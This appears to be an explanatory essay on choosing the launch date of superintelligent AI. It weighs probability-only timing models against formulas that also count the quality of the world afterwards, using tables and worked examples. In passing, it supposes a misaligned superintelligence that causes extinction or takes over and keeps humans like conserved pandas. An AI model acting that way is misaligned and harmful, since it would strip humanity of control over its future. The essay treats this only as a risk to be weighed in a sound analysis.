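# Comparing the timing of a risky transition: should the quality of the world afterwards count as well as the probability of catastrophe?

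## What is being compared when the date of a dangerous transition is chosen

Some decisions are more about when to take a dangerous step than whether to take it. A patient with a failing heart may have surgery this month or next year. A government may try a technology for cooling the climate now or after ten more years of study. Here, *transition* means a large, hard-to-reverse change whose date people can influence, and *catastrophe* means an outcome that destroys nearly all the value the future could have had.

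Most writing on such choices concerns one transition, the launch of superintelligent AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human beings across a wide range of tasks; superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, uses the terms in roughly this way. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, does not define them precisely, because his argument does not depend on the boundary between them. Both consider a launch that could go very badly if the system's goals conflict with human survival, or very well if the system is aligned, meaning that its goals are good for people. An aligned superintelligence might cure most diseases and help to prevent wars and plagues. A real launch may be a long series of releases with no single date, but Bostrom treats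 it as one event because this makes the tradeoffs easier to see, and he expects them to carry over to messier cases.

### Expected value, and the price of waiting

To compare dates, we need a way to score gambles. The usual score is expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose an operation gives a patient twenty more years with probability 0.9 and kills him with probability 0.1. Its expected value is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 0 = 18 years, which is the average over many patients in the same position. If refusing the operation gives him five more years for certain, the operation is a much better bet.

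The patient could instead wait a year for a better surgeon, who would raise the chance of success to 0.95, but the disease has a 3% chance of killing him first. His chance of surviving would then be 0.97 × 0.95, or about 0.92, against 0.90 today, so he should wait. If the disease has a 7% chance of killing him within the year, his chance if he waits drops to 0.88 and he should have the operation now. Both calculations ignore the extra year he lives before a later operation. They also assume that the twenty years afterwards are equally good whenever he has the operation, an assumption that will matter a good deal.

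Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to heart surgery rather than to the more familiar Russian roulette. Someone who declines to play Russian roulette is safe, but a heart patient who declines surgery is still ill, just as a world that delays superintelligence still faces its other dangers.

### State risk and transition risk

The patient faces two kinds of danger, and delay affects them differently. The disease is a *state risk*, a danger that accumulates for as long as someone stays in a given condition. The operation carries a *transition risk* (also called a "step risk"), which he incurs once, by going through with it. The EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and gives asteroids as the standard example of a state risk, since the chance that one of a certain size hits the Earth by 2030 is higher than the chance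 by 2029.

State risk compounds over time. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) defines a hazard rate as the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, where catastrophe means human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. If the hazard rate is a constant *h*, the probability of lasting *t* years is e^(−*ht*). This approaches zero as *t* grows, so even a small constant hazard eventually makes catastrophe certain. A hazard of 0.1% a year, for example, leaves a 99.9% chance of lasting one year, about 90% for a century and 37% for a thousand years.

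Changing the date of a transition does not by itself change its risk. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out, if developing a technology is an experiment with a fixed chance of disaster, that chance is the same whenever the experiment is run. Delay reduces the risk only if people use the time, for instance to work on alignment or test the system. It can also increase the risk. McAleese lists war among the things that could raise the danger from AI, along with a "hardware overhang", a stock of computing power that builds up during a delay and makes progress more abrupt once development resumes.

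McAleese also gives rough numbers for this tradeoff. He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. He puts the risk from natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes at 1 in 10,000 per century, or one in a million per year. (Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite a similar estimate, a natural extinction hazard below 1 in 870,000 a year.) If these were the only other dangers, a year's delay would remove about ten thousand times as much risk as it added.

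Nuclear war and engineered pathogens are also state risks, and far larger than the natural ones. McAleese's break-even point is a background danger of about 1% a year. Humanity should delay the transition if the danger is lower than that and hurry if it is higher. According to the reading-group post *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom judged in his 2014 book that the state risks of the pre-AI world were low relative to the risk of the AI transition, which would favour waiting. McAleese calls his own estimates very uncertain but argues that getting the order of magnitude right is enough. That is fair for the natural dangers, which are four orders of magnitude below the break-even point, but it would be little help to someone who thought the background danger was half a percent a year, which is within a factor of two of it.

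### Binder's model

In Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), which Bostrom describes as a minimalist timing model, the only goal is to maximize the probability of a "win-state" in which humanity achieves its full potential. Binder assumes that humanity faces a background rate of extinction, *h*, until it builds a superintelligence. It can do so at any time *t*, and the system is aligned with probability *a*(*t*), which rises as safety work proceeds. An aligned system takes humanity to the win-state, while an unaligned one causes extinction.

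The probability of winning with a launch at time *t* is the chance of lasting until then multiplied by the chance that the system is aligned. With a constant hazard:

*W*(*t*) = e^(−*ht*) × *a*(*t*)

Waiting raises the second factor of *W*, the probability of alignment, by *a*′(*t*) per year, but the background hazard shrinks the first factor, the probability of survival, by the fraction *h* each year. *W* therefore rises while the proportional growth rate of the probability of alignment, *a*′(*t*) / *a*(*t*), is greater than *h*, and falls when it is smaller. The best time to launch is when the two rates are equal.

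Binder illustrates the rule with a background hazard of 0.1% a year and a misalignment risk that falls by 10% a year. The results below combine these figures with McAleese's starting risk of 50%.

| Years waited | Chance of lasting until launch | Chance the system is aligned | Chance of the win-state | Yearly proportional gain in alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 10% |
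| 10 | 99.0% | 81.6% | 80.8% | 2.3% |
| 20 | 98.0% | 93.2% | 91.4% | 0.73% |
| 40 | 96.1% | 99.1% | 95.2% | 0.09% |
| 60 | 94.2% | 99.9% | 94.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 90.5% | nearly 100% | 90.5% | nearly 0 |

The best date is after about 39 years, when the last column has fallen to 0.1%, equal to the background hazard. The first twenty years of waiting add 41 percentage points to the chance of winning, but the next twenty add fewer than four.

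If misalignment risk falls at the rate *k*, the rule is satisfied when that risk equals *h* / (*h* + *k*), which is about 1% with these figures. This acceptable risk doesn't depend on the starting risk, which affects only how long humanity needs to reach the threshold. From a starting risk of 90%, the wait would be about 45 years. The acceptable risk does depend heavily on the background hazard *h*. If *h* is 1% a year, the acceptable risk is about 9%, and the best launch date from a 50% start comes after only 17 years.

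Binder concludes from this that making AI safer could make extinction more likely. A government that fears destruction in a nuclear war has a higher *h* for its own survival than humanity has for the survival of the species, so it will rationally accept a riskier launch. Suppose the highest risk the government would accept is 9%, and the highest humanity should accept is 1%. A published safety technique that cuts the risk from 12% to 5% could then prompt the government to launch at once, even though humanity would do better to wait.

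The model also shows a flaw in McAleese's break-even figure, which treats one percentage point of alignment progress as equal in value to avoiding 1% of background danger. At a 50% chance of alignment, one point is a proportional gain of 2%, so Binder's rule favours waiting with a background hazard of up to 2% a year. The tolerable hazard is higher than 1% because half of the worlds that the background danger destroys would have been destroyed at launch anyway. McAleese's figure becomes right only as the chance of alignment approaches 100%.

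The rule has two limits. It finds a peak, but a later peak may be higher if safety research stalls for a time and then picks up again. And if the background hazard never falls below some fixed level, then under the model it is best to launch eventually, no matter how dangerous the system remains, because never launching makes extinction certain.

### The single win-state

The fourth column of the table gives the probability of reaching the transition and getting through it without catastrophe (first-stage survival). Binder ranks dates only by this number. Because he assumes nothing goes wrong after a successful launch, this is the same as ranking them by the total probability of catastrophe. This is a *probability-only comparison*. McAleese also makes one, aiming to minimise total existential risk.

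In a footnote to his third assumption, Binder acknowledges that the model leaves out the possibility that some win-states are much better than others. He also assumes that the win-state is so valuable that any happiness or suffering before it can be neglected. The model also leaves out futures worse than extinction.

If there is a single win-state with value *V*, and extinction counts as zero, the expected value of launching at time *t* is *V* × *W*(*t*). *V* multiplies every row of the table by the same amount, so the row with the highest probability also has the highest expected value, and probability alone is enough to choose the date. If the value of the win-state depends on when humanity reaches it, the multiplier differs between rows, and the safest date may not be the best one.

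The quality of the world after the transition might depend on the launch date. A society that launches later may have learned to reason better about what it wants from the technology, or may have well-aligned systems where an earlier launch would have produced barely good enough ones. Delay could also make the later world worse. Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause could require a strong apparatus of control and make totalitarianism more likely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues more generally against the "all or nothing" view, on which humanity either fails at alignment and is permanently disempowered, or succeeds and has AI solve its remaining problems. If that view is wrong, avoiding catastrophe leaves open a wide range of futures, some much better than others. Binder's footnote therefore raises a question that cannot be answered with his model, which is whether the launch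 date changes the quality of the world that follows if catastrophe is avoided, and whether it does so enough to alter which date is best.

### Before and after, early and late

Binder's footnote raises the question of how the quality of the world after an early launch would differ from its quality after a late one. This is easy to confuse with the difference in quality between life before a launch and life after it. People who write about timing often say that life after a successful transition would be far better than life now, and they include that difference in their models. In one of his models, Bostrom gives each year of life one quality weight before the launch and a higher one after it. The higher weight is the same whether the launch comes next year or in fifty years, so the model doesn't compare the worlds that follow early and late launches.

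The heart patient can have both. He may be in constant pain until the operation, which is a reason to have it soon. That is a difference between before and after. His heart may also be scarring as he waits, so that a later operation would restore less of his strength, or next year's surgeon may have a technique that leaves patients fitter. Those are differences between an early recovery and a late one, and they can favor either date. He could know exactly how much better he will feel after surgery than he does today without knowing whether an early or a late operation would leave him in better health.

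In the table, the probability of avoiding catastrophe is 95.2% for a launch after 40 years and 94.1% for a launch after 60. If the world after a successful launch is a thousand times as good as the present one, whenever the launch happens, the earlier date is still better, because the factor of a thousand applies to both. But suppose the world reached after 60 years is 2% better than the one reached after 40. Counting the 40-year world as 1, the expected values are 0.952 for the earlier launch and 1.02 × 0.941, or about 0.96, for the later one. The later date is now the better choice, even though it carries the higher probability of catastrophe. This is a *timing reversal*, a change in which date is best caused by adding a term to the comparison. A difference of 2% is enough here because the probabilities are so close. For an immediate launch to be better than one after 40 years, the world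 it led to would have to be almost twice as good as the 40-year world.

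## Deciding whether the probability of catastrophe is enough by itself

Nobody knows much about how good the world would be after a launch in twenty years compared with a launch in forty. Under some conditions, an estimate of the difference couldn't change the decision, so it makes sense to check for those conditions first.

Suppose that a launch at a given date avoids catastrophe with probability *P*. The future is worth *K* on average if humanity avoids catastrophe and *C* if it doesn't, and waiting for that date costs *D*. The expected value of the date is then:

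*P* × *K* + (1 − *P*) × *C* − *D*

Comparing probabilities alone is safe if a successful transition leads to an equally good future whenever it happens (*K* is constant), catastrophes are equally bad whenever they happen (*C* is constant), and delay itself does almost no harm (*D* is always close to zero). Only *P* then varies between dates, so it determines the ranking, provided *K* is greater than *C*. The same is true of Binder's single win-state.

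The following example shows how each condition can fail. Launching now has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and launching in 20 years has a 95% chance. A good future counts as 100 and a catastrophe as 0, except where the table changes one of these values.

| Case | Expected value of launching now | Expected value of launching in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | 90 | 95 |
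| The later world is 8% worse | 90 | 87.4 |
| A later catastrophe counts as −200 | 90 | 85 |
| The good future ends a century from now | 90 | 76 |

In the second row, enforcing a 20-year pause might have left behind controls that nobody ever lifted. The early launch is better if the loss of quality is more than about 5.3%.

In the third row, an early catastrophe is quick extinction and a late one is a permanent police state full of suffering. This difference causes the timing reversal. If catastrophes counted as −200 at both dates, the early launch would score 70 and the late one 85, and ranking the dates by probability of catastrophe would again give the right order.

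In the last row, each good year counts equally, years before the launch don't count, and a 20-year wait uses up a fifth of the good future. The wait matters less if the good future is longer. If that future ends more than 380 years from today, the later launch is better.

The conditions concern averages, so futures after a successful launch could range from mediocre to superb without changing the ranking, as long as the mix is the same for every launch date.

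### Astronomical waste

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) considers a far longer horizon than 380 years. It begins with an apparently overwhelming case for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. An advanced civilization might build a computer around each star that performs 10⁴² operations per second, and simulating a human mind might take 10¹⁷ operations per second. The supercluster could therefore support about 10³⁸ lives per century, so each second of delay in colonizing it means about 10²⁹ fewer lives. Even if only biological humans are possible, with ten billion around each star, the loss is more than ten trillion potential lives per second.

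Bostrom then compares this loss with the risk of never colonizing at all. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people can influence last for years or decades. He calculates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years (1% of a billion years). At that rate, a 20-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by two millionths of a percentage point. He concludes that utilitarians can replace "maximize expected aggregate utility" with the simpler maxim "Minimize existential risk!"

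This is a very strong defense of the condition that delay does almost no harm, for anyone who gives future lives about the same weight as present ones. (Bostrom makes an exception for people who care mainly about those already alive, many of whom would die during a long wait.) It doesn't support the condition that the future is equally good whenever the transition happens. A lasting 1% improvement in a billion-year future is also worth ten million years of delay, because the value of quality, like the value of survival, grows in proportion to the length of the future. Bostrom's calculation counts lives and assumes only that they would be worth living, so it gives a universe of mildly pleasant lives the same value as a universe of magnificent ones.

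He later offered a rule of thumb for people acting on impartial concern, which he called *Maxipok*: maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", one that avoids existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is anything that permanently and drastically destroys humanity's potential, so the rule covers more than extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organization Forethought, gives examples in which people survive, such as a global totalitarian regime that never ends, or a misaligned AI that takes over and conserves human beings much as we have conserved giant pandas, in a future otherwise almost without value. Maxipok therefore already accounts for the largest differences in quality, but not for how good the OK outcomes are.

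### A case where the safest option is worse

*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that these remaining differences can be large enough to make Maxipok harmful. In its main example, terrorists have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone, and governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. A world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilization 5% less valuable at all future times. Under Maxipok, they should form the world government, even though the expected value is 95 with it and 99 without it.

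The paper divides an action's effect into two parts. Let *P*b be the probability of avoiding catastrophe under a baseline, such as doing nothing, and *K*b the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. *P*x and *K*x are the same quantities if someone takes the action. With catastrophe counted as zero:

existential impact = (*P*x − *P*b) × *K*b

trajectory impact = *P*x × (*K*x − *K*b)

The world government has an existential impact of 0.01 × 100 = 1 and a trajectory impact of 1 × (95 − 100) = −5, for a net loss of 4. In the second row of the table above, waiting 20 years has an existential impact of 5 and a trajectory impact of −7.6. A comparison based only on the probability of catastrophe includes the 5 but leaves out the −7.6.

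*K* can also fall without any particular world getting worse. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) points out that a world that needed saving from extinction is more likely to be badly coordinated or poorly run, so it will probably do worse afterwards. Suppose a delay saves five worlds in a hundred that an early launch would have destroyed, and that these five are worth only 50 each, while the ninety that survive either way are worth 100 each. Waiting then has an expected value of 92.5, compared with 90 for launching early. If the five saved worlds were as good as the others, waiting would have an expected value of 95, so their lower quality halves the benefit of waiting.

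A rule of thumb needs only to give good advice most of the time, so one invented case about terrorists doesn't refute it. *Beyond Existential Risk* tests a more exact version of Maxipok: in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that does nearly the best overall must also do nearly the best on existential impact alone. "Nearly the best" might mean 90% of the maximum overall and 88% on existential impact. This version would follow from a claim that the paper calls *Dichotomy*, together with two modest assumptions. According to Dichotomy, possible futures form two clusters, one near zero in value and one very high, with little in between, and nothing anyone does can move a future out of the clusters. The two assumptions are that people can change the probability of landing in the bad cluster, and that differences within a cluster are small compared with the gap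 between the two. If all of this holds, the only useful thing anyone can do is raise the probability of landing in the high cluster.

In a passage the paper quotes, Bostrom writes that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad, and less useful when they vary continuously.

Comparing two launch dates by the probability of catastrophe alone, however, requires a weaker assumption than Dichotomy. The surviving futures only need to have the same average quality at both dates, even if their quality varies widely. Refuting Dichotomy shows that this average could differ between dates, but one must still show that it does. *Beyond Existential Risk* lists changing the date of AGI among the ways to improve the long-term future, on the grounds that more time would let humanity deliberate, but it doesn't estimate the size of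 the effect.

### Would surviving civilizations converge?

Bostrom expects something like Dichotomy because many sufficiently good civilizations might drift toward the best possible course over time. *Beyond Existential Risk* compares this to gravity, where a passing object either escapes a planet or gets pulled in. On this view, a society good enough to achieve 1% of what is possible would go on to achieve 90%, while a society below some threshold would drift toward achieving nothing.

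The paper's main objection is a thought experiment about an immortal dictator who rules the world. He might learn what is morally valuable and not care. If he suspected that the knowledge would change him, he might avoid learning it. Cultural evolution couldn't force him onto a particular path either, since he would have no competitors. The result could be anything from wonderful to terrible, depending on what he wanted.

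A defender of convergence can answer that people's appetite for spending on themselves tends to flatten out as they get richer, while their appetite for spending on moral causes may not. Suppose someone gets utility 1,000 × ln(*x*) from spending *x* on himself and utility *y* from spending *y* on doing good. The next dollar he spends on himself is worth 1,000/*x* to him, while a dollar spent on doing good is always worth 1, so he spends the first 1,000 on himself and gives away the rest. He gives away half of a fortune of 2,000 and all but a millionth of a fortune of a billion, though he is no more generous in the second case. In a sufficiently rich future, then, even people with a weak wish to do good would devote nearly all their wealth to it.

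This does show that a few steady desires could direct most of the universe's resources, but those desires needn't be good ones. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests several that could keep using more resources without limit. Some people may want to live as long as possible, or to collect star systems as a hobby. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, their competition can absorb any amount of wealth, even though each of them would stop after winning. And people who sincerely want to do good may be wrong about what is good and build endless temples to their god.

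The temple example can also support an objection to the paper. Perhaps the best use of resources is so much better than the others that a universe full of temples is worth almost nothing by comparison. A surviving civilization would then either find the best use and produce enormous value or miss it and produce negligible value, as Dichotomy claims. This is a better defense of Dichotomy than convergence on the good alone, because it accepts that the dictator and the temples are possible and counts them as failures.

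Whether the probability of catastrophe is enough by itself depends on a claim that the paper calls the *extremity of the best*: other likely and worthwhile uses of resources yield, on average, less than a thousandth as much value as the best. This claim is about likely uses, so it doesn't follow from the fact that nearly all possible arrangements of matter are worthless. Nearly all possible arrangements of matter are also not working cars, but car companies still make them.

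Limited evidence suggests that a few experiences are far better than the rest. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky described the moments before his epileptic seizures in similar terms. In one survey, more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

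On the other side, the perceived strength of light, sound and weight grows only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may behave the same way. The paper also offers a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of your life and three days of the best experience possible for any being, followed by a neutral existence for the rest of the ten years. Three days is a little under a thousandth of ten years, so anyone who prefers the first option is denying that the best possible experience is more than about a thousand times as good as their own best moments. Most people probably would prefer it, although they may be poor judges of experiences that humans did not evolve to have. The paper takes no position on how extreme the best experiences could be, which seems right because anecdotes about love and epilepsy are weak evidence about the best use of a galaxy.

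Another problem for Dichotomy, even if the claim is true, is that different groups might control different parts of the universe and use them differently. If groups that pursue the best use hold 30% of the resources and everyone else produces almost nothing of value, the future is worth about 30% of what it could have been. Their share could be anything from 0% to 100%, and events around the time of settlement could change it. One possible reply is that with thousands of independent groups, the average would be about the same whatever anyone did beforehand. That would justify comparing probabilities of catastrophe alone, without Dichotomy, but only if the launch date had no systematic effect on which kinds of groups ended up with the most resources.

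The reply about temples also creates a problem for anyone who wants to rank launch dates. If surviving civilizations end up either superb or worthless, the worthless ones are existential catastrophes, and the probability of catastrophe has to include them. Binder's survival probabilities, 95.2% for a launch after 40 years and 94.1% for one after 60, account only for extinction. If half of the worlds that survive the 40-year launch become superb, the overall chance of a superb future is 47.6%. If 51% of those that survive the 60-year launch do, because people had longer to think, the overall chance is 48.0% and the later date is better. Someone who accepts that surviving civilizations end up at one of these two extremes can still rank dates by probability alone, but has to estimate how the date affects a society's values and institutions, which is most of the work that leaving out quality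 was meant to avoid.

### A ceiling on value, and no floor

Dichotomy could also hold because value has an upper limit, which would make a near-best future easy to reach. A future might contain a hundred billion people living freely and happily, at peace, on a restored Earth. Few of us would exchange a guarantee of that future for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. If total value levels off near this point, most surviving civilizations might come close to the maximum, and differences among them would hardly matter.

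*Beyond Existential Risk* objects that the limit would have to fall within a narrow range, low enough for most futures to approach it but high enough that the present world hasn't. It adds that if the limit applies to the total value of the universe, including any alien civilizations, humanity's contribution could be a small addition to a very large total. A curve that levels off is still nearly straight over such a small range, so twice as much good would be worth about twice as much.

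Bad futures raise a more serious problem. A hell with ten times as many victims does seem roughly ten times as bad, even though a happy world ten times the size may not seem ten times as good. If value has an upper limit but no lower limit, some catastrophes can be worse than others by any amount, so the condition that all catastrophes are equally bad fails. There are roughly 10²² star systems within reach, so a universe devoted to suffering could be more than 10²² times as bad as the happy Earth is good. Even a minute probability of such a universe would then give humanity's survival a negative expected value, making extinction the better outcome. Few people who accept an upper limit on value would accept that conclusion, and extinction is not what one would choose by following Maxipok.

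The paper's last argument against Dichotomy is that nobody should be confident about how value is distributed. Someone who gives some credence to the view that value falls into two clusters and some to the view that it is spread out should expect a mixture, which isn't dichotomous. The paper admits that this argument is incomplete, because two-cluster theories can dominate the calculation even at low credence if far more is at stake under them. It replies that the same reasoning would then let a theory with still higher stakes dominate, and so on without end. That is a good reason to distrust the method, but it doesn't show how likely Dichotomy is. The argument from divided resources is more convincing because it doesn't require comparing stakes across moral theories.

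All of this assumes that differences in quality would last. If the effects of everything short of extinction fade over time, the launch date will make little difference to quality, however varied the possible futures are.

### Leaving value out anyway

People can reject Dichotomy and still want to compare dates by probability alone, partly because estimates of quality are weak and easy to manipulate. A company that wants to launch early can claim that doing so would make the world freer or richer, and nobody can prove it wrong. The probability of catastrophe is hard to estimate too, but researchers can at least test a system for dangerous behavior and check whether particular safeguards work.

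This is a good reason to be suspicious of anyone whose estimate of quality happens to favor what they already wanted. But ranking dates by *P* alone gives the same result as assigning *K* the same number at every date, so leaving quality out amounts to assuming that it is equal across dates. People who do this without looking for reasons why the later world would be better or worse are making that assumption by accident. It may be a sensible assumption for someone who has looked and found the reasons evenly balanced.

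The probabilities, including McAleese's, are uncertain too. They also depend on judgments about quality, because someone has to decide how bad a future must be to count as a catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe is any future worth less than 10% of the best. On probability of catastrophe alone, a launch certain to produce a future worth 11% then ranks above one with a 95% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction, although the first launch's expected value is less than an eighth of the second's. Moving the cutoff from 10% to 12% reverses the ranking, so an analyst can choose the cutoff to get the answer they want.

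Decision-makers can limit the bending without ignoring quality. In the example at the start of this section, the early launch is better only if the later world is at least 5.3% worse. Calculating that threshold requires no estimate of quality. Decision-makers can then argue about whether a loss of that size is plausible, which is easier than agreeing on how good each world would be.

A separate doubt is whether anyone can improve the long-term future. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* calls this the strongest argument against its own view that improving the quality of surviving futures is about as important as ensuring survival. The doubt matters a lot to donors, who can fund something else, but less to decisions about timing. Governments and companies will launch at some date whether or not they know how to improve the future, and the date they choose will bring any difference in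 quality with it.

Another reason for leaving value out is that countries would have to agree on less. The United States and China could probably agree that they don't want everyone to die, but they would find it much harder to agree on what an ideal civilization looks like.

But agreeing to avoid ruin doesn't always determine which date the parties should choose. If two dates are about equally safe, the parties need another way to decide. They may also disagree about what counts as ruin. *Beyond Existential Risk* assumes that a strong world government would reduce the future's value by 5%, but such a government might seem a catastrophe to someone who values liberty above everything and an improvement to someone who values order. A treaty that recommended the safest date without accounting for these differences would suit some parties much better than others.

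Some aspects of quality may also be easier to agree on than a complete ideal. *Introducing Better Futures* uses the word *viatopia* for a state of society from which people could steer toward a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. In such a society, existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions after careful reflection. Countries with incompatible ideals could each prefer viatopia to a future controlled by someone else, and could ask which launch date makes it more likely.

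### Safety first

Some people would rank dates by the probability of catastrophe even if they had perfect estimates of quality, because they reject expected value as a guide when ruin is possible. *Safety First and the Holding of Assets* (Econometrica, 1952), by the economist A. D. Roy, sets out a well-known rule of this kind for investors. The investor picks a disaster level and chooses the portfolio with the lowest probability of falling below it. A published *Comment* on a later paper about the rule contrasts Roy's investor, who wants to survive, with Harry Markowitz's, who maximizes expected utility.

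Suppose the returns of two portfolios are normally distributed. Portfolio A has an average return of 4% with a standard deviation of 5%, and portfolio B has an average return of 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. For an investor who would be ruined by losing more than 10%, the probability of disaster is about 0.3% with A and 14% with B. Under Roy's rule, the investor chooses A, even though B earns three times as much on average.

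The choice depends on the disaster level. An investor who needs a return of at least 3% to pay a debt has a 42% chance of falling short with A and a 33% chance with B, so the rule now selects B, the riskier portfolio. The rule also ignores differences between outcomes on the same side of the disaster level. If the level is a 10% loss, the rule gives an investor no reason to prefer losing 11% to losing 90%, or a large gain to a small one.

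*Safety First* (Levy and Sarnat, 1972) presents the rule as an expected-utility principle. If every outcome below the disaster level has a utility of 0 and every other outcome has a utility of 1, expected utility equals the probability of avoiding disaster, so maximizing it minimizes the probability of disaster. Binder's single win-state has the same structure. A person who applies safety first to launch dates is therefore still valuing the worlds that follow, and she gives all the acceptable ones the same value. The two clusters of Dichotomy then describe what she cares about, and she has to defend them as a preference even if possible futures are spread out evenly.

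One motive for judging by the probability of catastrophe alone comes from the limits of ordinary expected utility. Ayres and Sandilya (1986), in *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion*, show that maximizing expected utility caps the share of utility one may sacrifice to prevent a catastrophe, and that this cap is proportional to the catastrophe's probability. If there is a 1% chance of losing everything, one should give up at most 1% to remove it. The world government would require giving up 5%, so it looks like a bad choice by this standard. Many people would feel that 5% is a reasonable sacrifice to ensure humanity survives the century, and they could take the cap as evidence against expected utility.

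Roy's rule is worse because it has no cap. Someone who follows it strictly would accept a future only just above the disaster level to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction. A person willing to give up more than 1% for safety, but not everything, needs a way to weigh quality against risk, which Roy's rule doesn't provide.

A more moderate rule is to set a maximum acceptable probability of disaster and choose the option with the highest expected value among those within that limit. If no option is within the limit, the rule is to choose the safest. This keeps much of the appeal of safety first, since no promised benefit can justify exceeding the limit. In Binder's illustration, with a limit of 10%, an immediate launch is ruled out because its risk is 50%. Every launch date from 20 to 100 years from now is within the limit, and the choice among those dates depends partly on how good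 a world each would lead to.

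## Writing the later value into the comparison

Once a planner has ruled out the most dangerous launch dates, she has to choose among those that remain, and for that she needs a formula with a term for the quality of the later world. William MacAskill and Philip Trammell propose one in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025):

expected value of the future ≈ S × F

S, for Surviving, is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century. F, for Flourishing, is the conditional value, meaning the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid that loss. MacAskill and Trammell built the model to compare uses of money and effort, and it needs one change before it can compare dates.

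### Surviving times Flourishing

The model measures value on a scale where the extinction of all Earth-originating life counts as zero and a "best feasible future" counts as 100%. A best feasible future is at the 99.99th percentile of the estimator's expectations, so she thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of anything better. A catastrophe is any event that practically guarantees a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero.

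The boundary for catastrophe is so low because the formula counts every catastrophe as worth zero. If the chance of catastrophe is 20%, the resulting error in expected value is at most 0.02 percentage points. If the boundary were 10%, each catastrophe could be worth almost 10%, and the error could be almost two percentage points.

With a low boundary for survival, F covers a wide range of futures. A permanent dictatorship worth 1% of the best feasible future counts as survival, and so does a future full of suffering that is far worse than extinction. MacAskill and Trammell therefore have to assume that F is positive on average. If the average were negative, raising the chance of survival would make the expected outcome worse.

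The benchmark also has to be the same for every date. Suppose an early launch leads to a world worth 25 on average, when the best feasible future is worth 100. A late launch leads to a world worth 20, after a decade of bad decisions has reduced the best feasible future to 60. The late world scores 33% against its own best future, which looks better than the early world's 25%, but it scores only 20% against the original 100.

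MacAskill and Trammell illustrate the model with S at 80% and F at 10%. Adding one percentage point to F then does eight times as much good as adding one point to S. A launch date that lowers S by one point is worth choosing if it raises F from 10% to just 10.13%. Nobody can estimate the quality of a future civilization to a hundredth of a percentage point, but comparing dates doesn't require knowing F's absolute level, as the reversal condition below will show.

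### Splitting survival at the transition

The full model has a third factor, the probability of surviving later centuries, over roughly the next billion years. MacAskill and Trammell assume that nobody can affect this probability and that it is the same for every action under comparison. They drop it because it multiplies every option by the same number.

They admit in a footnote that the first assumption isn't strictly true. They argue that relaxing either assumption would strengthen their case for working on F, partly because efforts to improve survival in later centuries would probably resemble efforts to improve F. That may justify dropping the factor when choosing between causes, but it doesn't justify dropping it when comparing launch dates, because a later launch might leave humanity much better or worse at surviving what comes next.

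The end of the century is also an awkward place to divide the risks. If one launch happens in 2040 and another in 2060, S includes sixty years of life after the first launch but only forty after the second. A launch in 2110 would fall outside S altogether. Dividing survival at the transition avoids this:

expected value of a date = S1 × S2 × F

S1 is first-stage survival, the probability Binder uses to rank dates. S2 is later survival, the probability of avoiding catastrophe after the transition, given that the transition went well. F is the expected value of the future, given that humanity gets through both stages.

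The numbers in this example are invented. A launch now has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe. If humanity waits ten years, alignment research raises that chance to nearly 91%, but a war or pandemic has a 3% chance of destroying civilization first, so S1 falls to 88%. The delay also gives governments time to build institutions that can control the weapons a superintelligence would make possible, which raises S2 from 80% to 90%. People have longer to work out what they want from the technology, so F rises from 25% to 30%.

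| Launch | S1 | S2 | F | S1 × S2 | S1 × S2 × F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.180 |
| In ten years | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.238 |
| In ten years, with a worse later world | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.158 |

On S1 alone, the early launch is better. Adding S2 reverses the order, because the late launch has the higher total probability of avoiding catastrophe, 79% against 72%. Adding F without S2 also reverses it, because the late launch scores 0.88 × 0.30 = 0.264 and the early launch scores 0.90 × 0.25 = 0.225. In the last row, the world is more authoritarian after the ten-year wait, with an F of 20%, and the early launch is better again.

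The first of these reversals does not depend on the quality of the later world, because someone who cares only about the probability of catastrophe would also choose the late launch if she counted catastrophes after the transition. A probability-only comparison that stops at the launch can therefore lead her to choose the option with the higher total probability of catastrophe.

### Worlds that barely survive

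A safer date can also lower the average F, as in the earlier case of the five saved worlds. MacAskill and Trammell give an example with a much stronger effect. The world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and an F of 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and an F of 1%. If someone prevents a catastrophe, the chance that she has saved a badly run world is 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.02), or 95%, so the average F of the worlds she saves is 1.9%.

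If an early launch carried these risks and a late launch carried none, waiting would raise the expected value from 9.6% to 10%, a gain of 4%. A planner who kept F the same at both dates would expect a gain of 25%.

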